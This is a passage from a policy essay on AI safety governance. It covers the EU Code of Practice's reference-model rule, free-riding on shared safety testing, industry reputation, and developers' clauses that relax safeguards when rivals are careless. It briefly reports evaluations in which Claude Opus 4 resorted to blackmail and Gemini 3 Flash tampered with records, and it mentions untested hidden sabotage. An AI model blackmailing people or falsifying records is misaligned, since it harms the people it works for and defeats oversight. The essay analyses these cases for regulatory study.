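The rule has a clearer gap for older models. Any model on the market before July 10, 2025 can be a reference without having completed the process if it meets the other two conditions. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A firm that cited Claude Opus 4 as a safe reference for loss of control would have to explain why the model's blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests wasn't a reasonable ground for concern.

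The gap becomes less important as models improve, because a new model qualifies only if it doesn't score materially higher than its reference. At the growth rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, the best models of December 2026 would manage tasks about 25 times as long as the best models of July 2025 could. No leading model could use a reference that old, but a small model might, and nobody would have had to assess that reference under the Code.

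Even the full process doesn't guarantee much independent checking. The developer decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office only has to receive the report, not agree with it. The developer may also have used no outside evaluators because it looked for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. So B could be relying on a judgement that nobody outside A has examined closely.

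### Smaller versions of the same model

The Code doesn't explain why it includes the rule, but its preamble says that firms need not repeat assessments that still fit a model's risks. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives a fuller account. Campos founded SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, and wasn't one of the drafting chairs. In his example, a developer trains a large, a medium and a small model (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

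A comment on the third draft supports this explanation. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed a measure that avoided "duplication of effort for derived models". That measure was probably a forerunner of the current rule.

For this purpose, the conditions mostly make sense. The developer has the weights, data and test records for all three models, and the smaller ones should score lower. If Haiku knows much less biology than Opus, the developer would learn little by taking a long study of whether Opus helps people make biological weapons and repeating it on Haiku.

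The saving is harder to justify for propensities. A smaller model may be less capable overall and also worse at judging when to stop. In the fraud scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, tampered with records about twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 runs of each, the gap is just short of statistical significance ($p$ = 0.06), but it is large enough to raise doubt that a lower capability score means safer behaviour.

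The Code partly deals with this by making the firm consider known differences in propensities and safeguards as well as scores. But a developer that has tested only the larger model for hidden sabotage doesn't know of any difference in the smaller one, so it has none to consider. The required safety margin should discourage such ignorance, but a clearer rule would require the firm to run the same propensity tests on both models and report the results.

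### When the reference model turns out to be unsafe

Suppose A's model helps an attacker shut down a power station. If A's model loses its status as a safe reference model, B has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. B may keep its own model on the market in the meantime.

That period is reasonable if B has merely lost access to some of A's records, but it looks far too long if the incident suggests that B's model has the same fault. In that case, other parts of the Code should apply sooner. B must update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time if a serious incident involving a "similar model" materially undermines the case that B's risks are acceptable. If B finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

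Under these rules, evidence of problems with a model applies more widely than evidence of its safety. A "similar model" is one that B assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, based on whatever public or private information it has, even if it hasn't seen the weights. So B may have to respond to an incident with A's closed model even though it couldn't have used that model's good safety record to skip outside evaluation. This difference is sensible for the same reason that a regulator can justify a class warning with weaker evidence than it would need for an approval.

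### Whether anyone has used the rule for a rival's model

Companies have had reason to plan for the rule. A template safety framework from METR (2025) includes a heading for similarly safe or safer models. But no press report seems to describe a signatory using the rule to rely on another company's model.

The lack of reports of a firm relying on a rival's model is weak evidence that none has. A firm explains its use of the rule in its report to the AI Office, which doesn't have to be public, and a similarly safe model is exempt from the duty to publish a summary. A firm could therefore rely on a rival's model without the rival or the firm's own customers finding out. The AI Office could fix this without revealing trade secrets by publishing which models count as similarly safe, for which risks, and which reference model each one relies on.

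## Preventing firms from relying on others' safety work without paying for it

If Firm B wins approval partly on Firm A's tests, A has paid for testing that helps its competitor. If this free-riding is easy, the next firm in A's position may wait for someone else to do the testing. Firms can also benefit from an industry's good reputation without helping to earn it, and some AI developers' policies let them relax their own safeguards when a rival is careless. A law can put a price on test data but can't easily put one on a reputation or a standard of behaviour, so those need other remedies.

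### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell agents built on the same model. A full safety evaluation costs $10 million, and approval is worth $14 million to each firm. The regulator will approve both agents if either firm pays for the evaluation, and each firm has to decide whether to pay without knowing what the other will do.

A firm that pays makes 4 million whatever the other does. A firm that waits makes 14 million if the other pays, and nothing if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that each firm pays. If $p$ were high, waiting would be more profitable, and if it were low, paying would be. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both firms use the same $p$ and neither can gain by changing it, the two choices are equally profitable:

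$$14 - 10 = 14p, \qquad p = \frac{4}{14} = \frac{2}{7}$$

The chance that neither firm pays is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{7}\right)^2 = \frac{25}{49} \approx 0.51$$

So about half the time, the firms go without an evaluation that would cost 10 million and be worth 28 million to them together.

Now suppose that a firm that relies on the other's evaluation must refund half the cost. A firm that pays makes 4 million if the other also pays, and 9 million if the other relies on it. A firm that waits makes 14 − 5 = 9 million if the other pays. The equilibrium becomes

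$$4p + 9(1-p) = 9p, \qquad p = \frac{9}{14}$$

and the chance that neither pays falls to $(5/14)^2$, or about 13%. The table compares these two rules with two alternatives.

| Rule | Chance that nobody tests | Chance that both test | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reliance | 51% | 8% | 4.0 million |
| Reliance with a refund of half the cost | 13% | 41% | 5.8 million |
| No reliance allowed | 0% | 100% | 4.0 million |
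| One joint test, with the cost split | 0% | 0% | 9.0 million |

If firms can rely on each other's safety work for free, a firm that pays alone makes 4 million while its rival makes 14 million, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pay. With the refund, both make 9 million whichever of them pays. They can still misjudge each other's plans, so a public register of tests under way would prevent much of the remaining waste.

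Free-riding gets worse in larger groups. If ten firms can rely on each other's safety work for free, each is indifferent between paying for the work and not paying when there is a 5/7 chance that none of the other nine pays. The chance that none of the ten pays is then $(5/7)^{10/9}$, or about 69%.

The game also assumes that one firm's evaluation completely covers the other's product, which is rarely true of AI agents. If a relying firm had to spend 6 million on tests of its own harness, it would make only 8 million by waiting for the other to pay. Each firm would then pay for the full evaluation half the time, and the chance that neither did would be 25%. Requiring every firm to do some of its own testing therefore improves incentives as well as safety.

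### Legal ways to put a price on data

One legal remedy is data exclusivity, a period during which the regulator won't approve a rival's product based on the first firm's data. Unlike a patent, it protects the test results rather than the invention. A rival that doesn't want to wait can still run its own trials. Exclusivity can give the first firm a good reason to pay for a drug trial whose results competitors could otherwise use for free.

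The usual objection to exclusivity is that it leads to duplicate testing. In the game, the second evaluation costs 10 million and the regulator learns little from it. A repeated drug trial may also give some patients a placebo when researchers already know the drug works.

Exclusivity can also encourage secrecy. Suppose A finds that the model it shares with B leaks addresses when a customer switches between two languages. A can fix its own harness and say nothing, leaving B's customers at risk. A regulator could avoid some of this by publishing A's results but refusing to count them towards B's approval until the exclusivity period ended or B paid.

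For AI, a long exclusivity period would be close to a ban on reliance, because developers often replace a model within a year. Compulsory compensation seems more suitable. B could rely on A's data at once without A's consent, and an arbitrator would set the price if they disagreed. Alternatively, firms that needed the same evidence could commission one test together and share the cost.

Half the cost is too much to charge a developer that could get equally strong evidence for less by running its own tests. In the earlier example of data leaks, A's year of records was worth at most 5,000 of B's test conversations. If B could run and check those for $2 each, it shouldn't have to pay more than $10,000, however much A spent.

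An equal split can also keep small firms out of the market. If approval were worth 14 million to A but only 4 million to B, B would lose money by paying A a 5 million refund. Dividing the cost in proportion to the value of approval would charge A about 7.8 million and B about 2.2 million, and both would still make a profit. Since firms would understate that value, the regulator might use their sales as a rough substitute.

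### The industry's good name

In the economist Jean Tirole's 1996 model of collective reputation, buyers see only part of each group member's past, so they judge the member partly by how the group has behaved. Members then decide whether behaving well is worthwhile, given how buyers will treat them.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI agents. Suppose being careful costs a firm 2 million dollars a year, a shop's trust is worth 10 million to the firm, and shops discover carelessness 40% of the time. Two situations can then sustain themselves. If shops trust every firm with a clean record, carelessness saves a firm 2 million but loses it an expected 4 million, so firms are careful. If shops distrust the whole industry, a clean record earns a firm nothing, so firms save money by being careless.

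Let $c$ be the share of firms that were careless and $d$ the chance that shops find out about a careless one. The probability that a firm with a clean record was careless is

$$\frac{c(1-d)}{c(1-d) + (1-c)}$$

Suppose shops find out about 40% of careless firms and accept a probability of up to 20% that a firm with a clean record is careless. If 10% of firms were careless, that probability would be about 6%. If half were, it would be 37.5%, so one such year would make shops distrust every firm, and being careful would no longer be profitable. New firms would inherit the distrust even though they had done nothing wrong, which is one of Tirole's main conclusions. But if shops found out about 90% of careless firms, the 37.5% would fall to about 9%, and a firm with a clean record could keep its customers despite the behaviour of the others.

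The American chemical industry had this problem in the 1980s. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. The most prominent cause was an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

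The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme's codes contained over 100 management practices but didn't say how much pollution a firm had to cut. Firms set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

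King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1990 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as one would expect of firms with more to lose from a bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to be members.

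Members of Responsible Care then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not in a stricter one that controlled for fixed differences between firms. That analysis could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there may have been too few. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

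The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation, that the programme drew outsiders' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. Membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless members look alike. Firms that stayed out could still benefit since, as Nash notes, firms can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits without joining.

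American nuclear power operators, who inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, have a stronger arrangement than the chemical industry. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks regulatory action, including a possible shutdown, as well as embarrassment. King and Lenox don't measure how much safer the inspections made the plants, so the comparison with chemicals is only suggestive.

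King later concluded that the more effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like peer inspection in 2025 when they tested each other's models, but neither could make the other fix anything, and each chose what to publish. An AI industry code that let developers judge their own compliance would have much the same weakness as Responsible Care, and a careful firm could still face a class warning because another was careless.

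### When a careless rival lowers the standard

Developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for and the safeguards they will use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen such frameworks measured risk partly against what competitors had released. The table shows the relevant clauses as of October 2025.

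| Developer | How a rival's model could matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic (since replaced) | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security if its model was not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
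| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including models with open weights |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest conditions. Before changing its safeguards in response to a rival, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

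However, under another part of the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release might therefore influence a routine decision without triggering the promised announcement. The clause may also change soon. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began revising the framework in August.

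Anthropic has already replaced its clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It does make some promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
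- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises use rivals' behaviour to raise Anthropic's standards, which is better than a clause that allows the company to lower them. But if even one competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer has to keep its promise to match the others. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

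Reactions to the change were mixed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Williams works, raises the concern that other firms will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. On balance, it still favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow. A personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

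#### The case for these clauses

If a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding it may achieve little. Suppose 1,000 people ask a careful firm's model for help with a weapon, and its filters stop 99% of them. A rival's model is equally capable and has no filters. If a share $s$ of the people refused then switch to the rival, the number who get help is

$$10 + 990s$$

If everyone switches, 1,000 people get help whether or not the careful firm keeps its filters. The filters then only add costs and sometimes block honest users.

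Safeguards can also be expensive enough to affect competition. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it needs. A rival that doesn't monitor its models could spend that money on improving them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

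#### The case against

The argument depends on how many people would switch. If only half did, 505 people would get help with the careful firm's filters in place, and nearly twice as many would without them. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know which model is riskiest or may find it hard to use. Attackers may also achieve more with two models than with either alone.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If A's agent leaks customers' data, a leak from B's agent is no less harmful to B's customers, and each additional agent that leaks data adds to the total harm. The risk of losing control of a model also grows with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

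A developer also has to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues point out that companies find it hard to assess even their own models, and that rivals keep some safeguards secret. Competitive pressure could make a company too ready to believe that others are careless. A firm that weakens its safeguards might also face greater legal liability, because it would struggle to claim it hadn't foreseen a risk it once guarded against.

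Even accurate comparisons can gradually lower standards. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk add up, as they can when each medical device is approved by comparison with an earlier one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would at least stop it from setting a new low. The other clauses that Williams and colleagues quote contain no such promise.

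The remedy is again a fixed baseline. Anthropic already suggests one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, comparing a model's help with what people could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023. But a fixed baseline would sometimes require a firm to keep costly safeguards that do little good, so it works best if a government applies it to every developer.

I think the case against lowering safeguards is stronger for loss of control and for most of the risks that matter to a shop. The case for lowering them is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, but only when an outsider has confirmed that an equally capable model is easy to get and use.

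### Options for AI systems

A common fund could pay for tests of models that many products share. Every firm that sells an agent would contribute in proportion to its sales, whether or not it used the results, so no firm could save money by waiting for others to pay for the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and such an institution could run the tests. The fund should use more than one tester, since a single contractor's mistake affected four developers in 2026. The shared tests could cover a model's abilities and known weaknesses, but each firm would still have to test its own harness and permissions.

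The regulator could offer paid access to data that a firm has already collected. Firm A would file its test results, and firm B would pay if it used them to reduce its own testing. The regulator would cap the price at what the replaced tests would have cost. Someone would have to check the data, because otherwise A could sell B a flattering record that neither firm had any reason to question. This market can't work if firms rely on each other's models in secret, which the EU's rules on visibility and reporting may allow.

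Safety records that name each developer would help careful firms escape a bad collective reputation. For each product, the regulator could publish the developer, the model version, and the number of conversations and serious incidents. The records should also show how hard each firm looks for failures, because otherwise a firm could improve its record by looking less.

Scores for written commitments are a weaker substitute, but they can show what is possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, but a company that copied the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 51%. That is evidence against a firm's excuse that nobody could do better. However, the scores measure what companies promise, and Responsible Care showed that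 firms can adopt good codes without improving faster than others.

Incident reports should be free to everyone. B can use a report of A's leak to look for the same fault, and A doesn't give up anything it paid to produce by sharing the report. Charging for reports would slow repairs and reward firms for having incidents. But A loses customers when it admits a leak, so it won't reliably report one voluntarily. Suppose a report costs A 3 million dollars in lost sales and saves ten other firms 1 million each. The industry as a whole gains 7 million, but A is better off not reporting the leak.

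A legal duty to report would fix this only if A expected to lose more money by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Reporting would cost A 3 million dollars, so if the regulator discovered 30% of hidden incidents, the fine would have to exceed 10 million dollars, assuming discovery cost A no additional sales. The fine could be lower if the regulator found more of the incidents, for example by checking samples of conversations and protecting employees who report them. The regulator could also reward a firm whose tests find a fault in a shared model before anyone is harmed, since that firm has done safety work for all the others.
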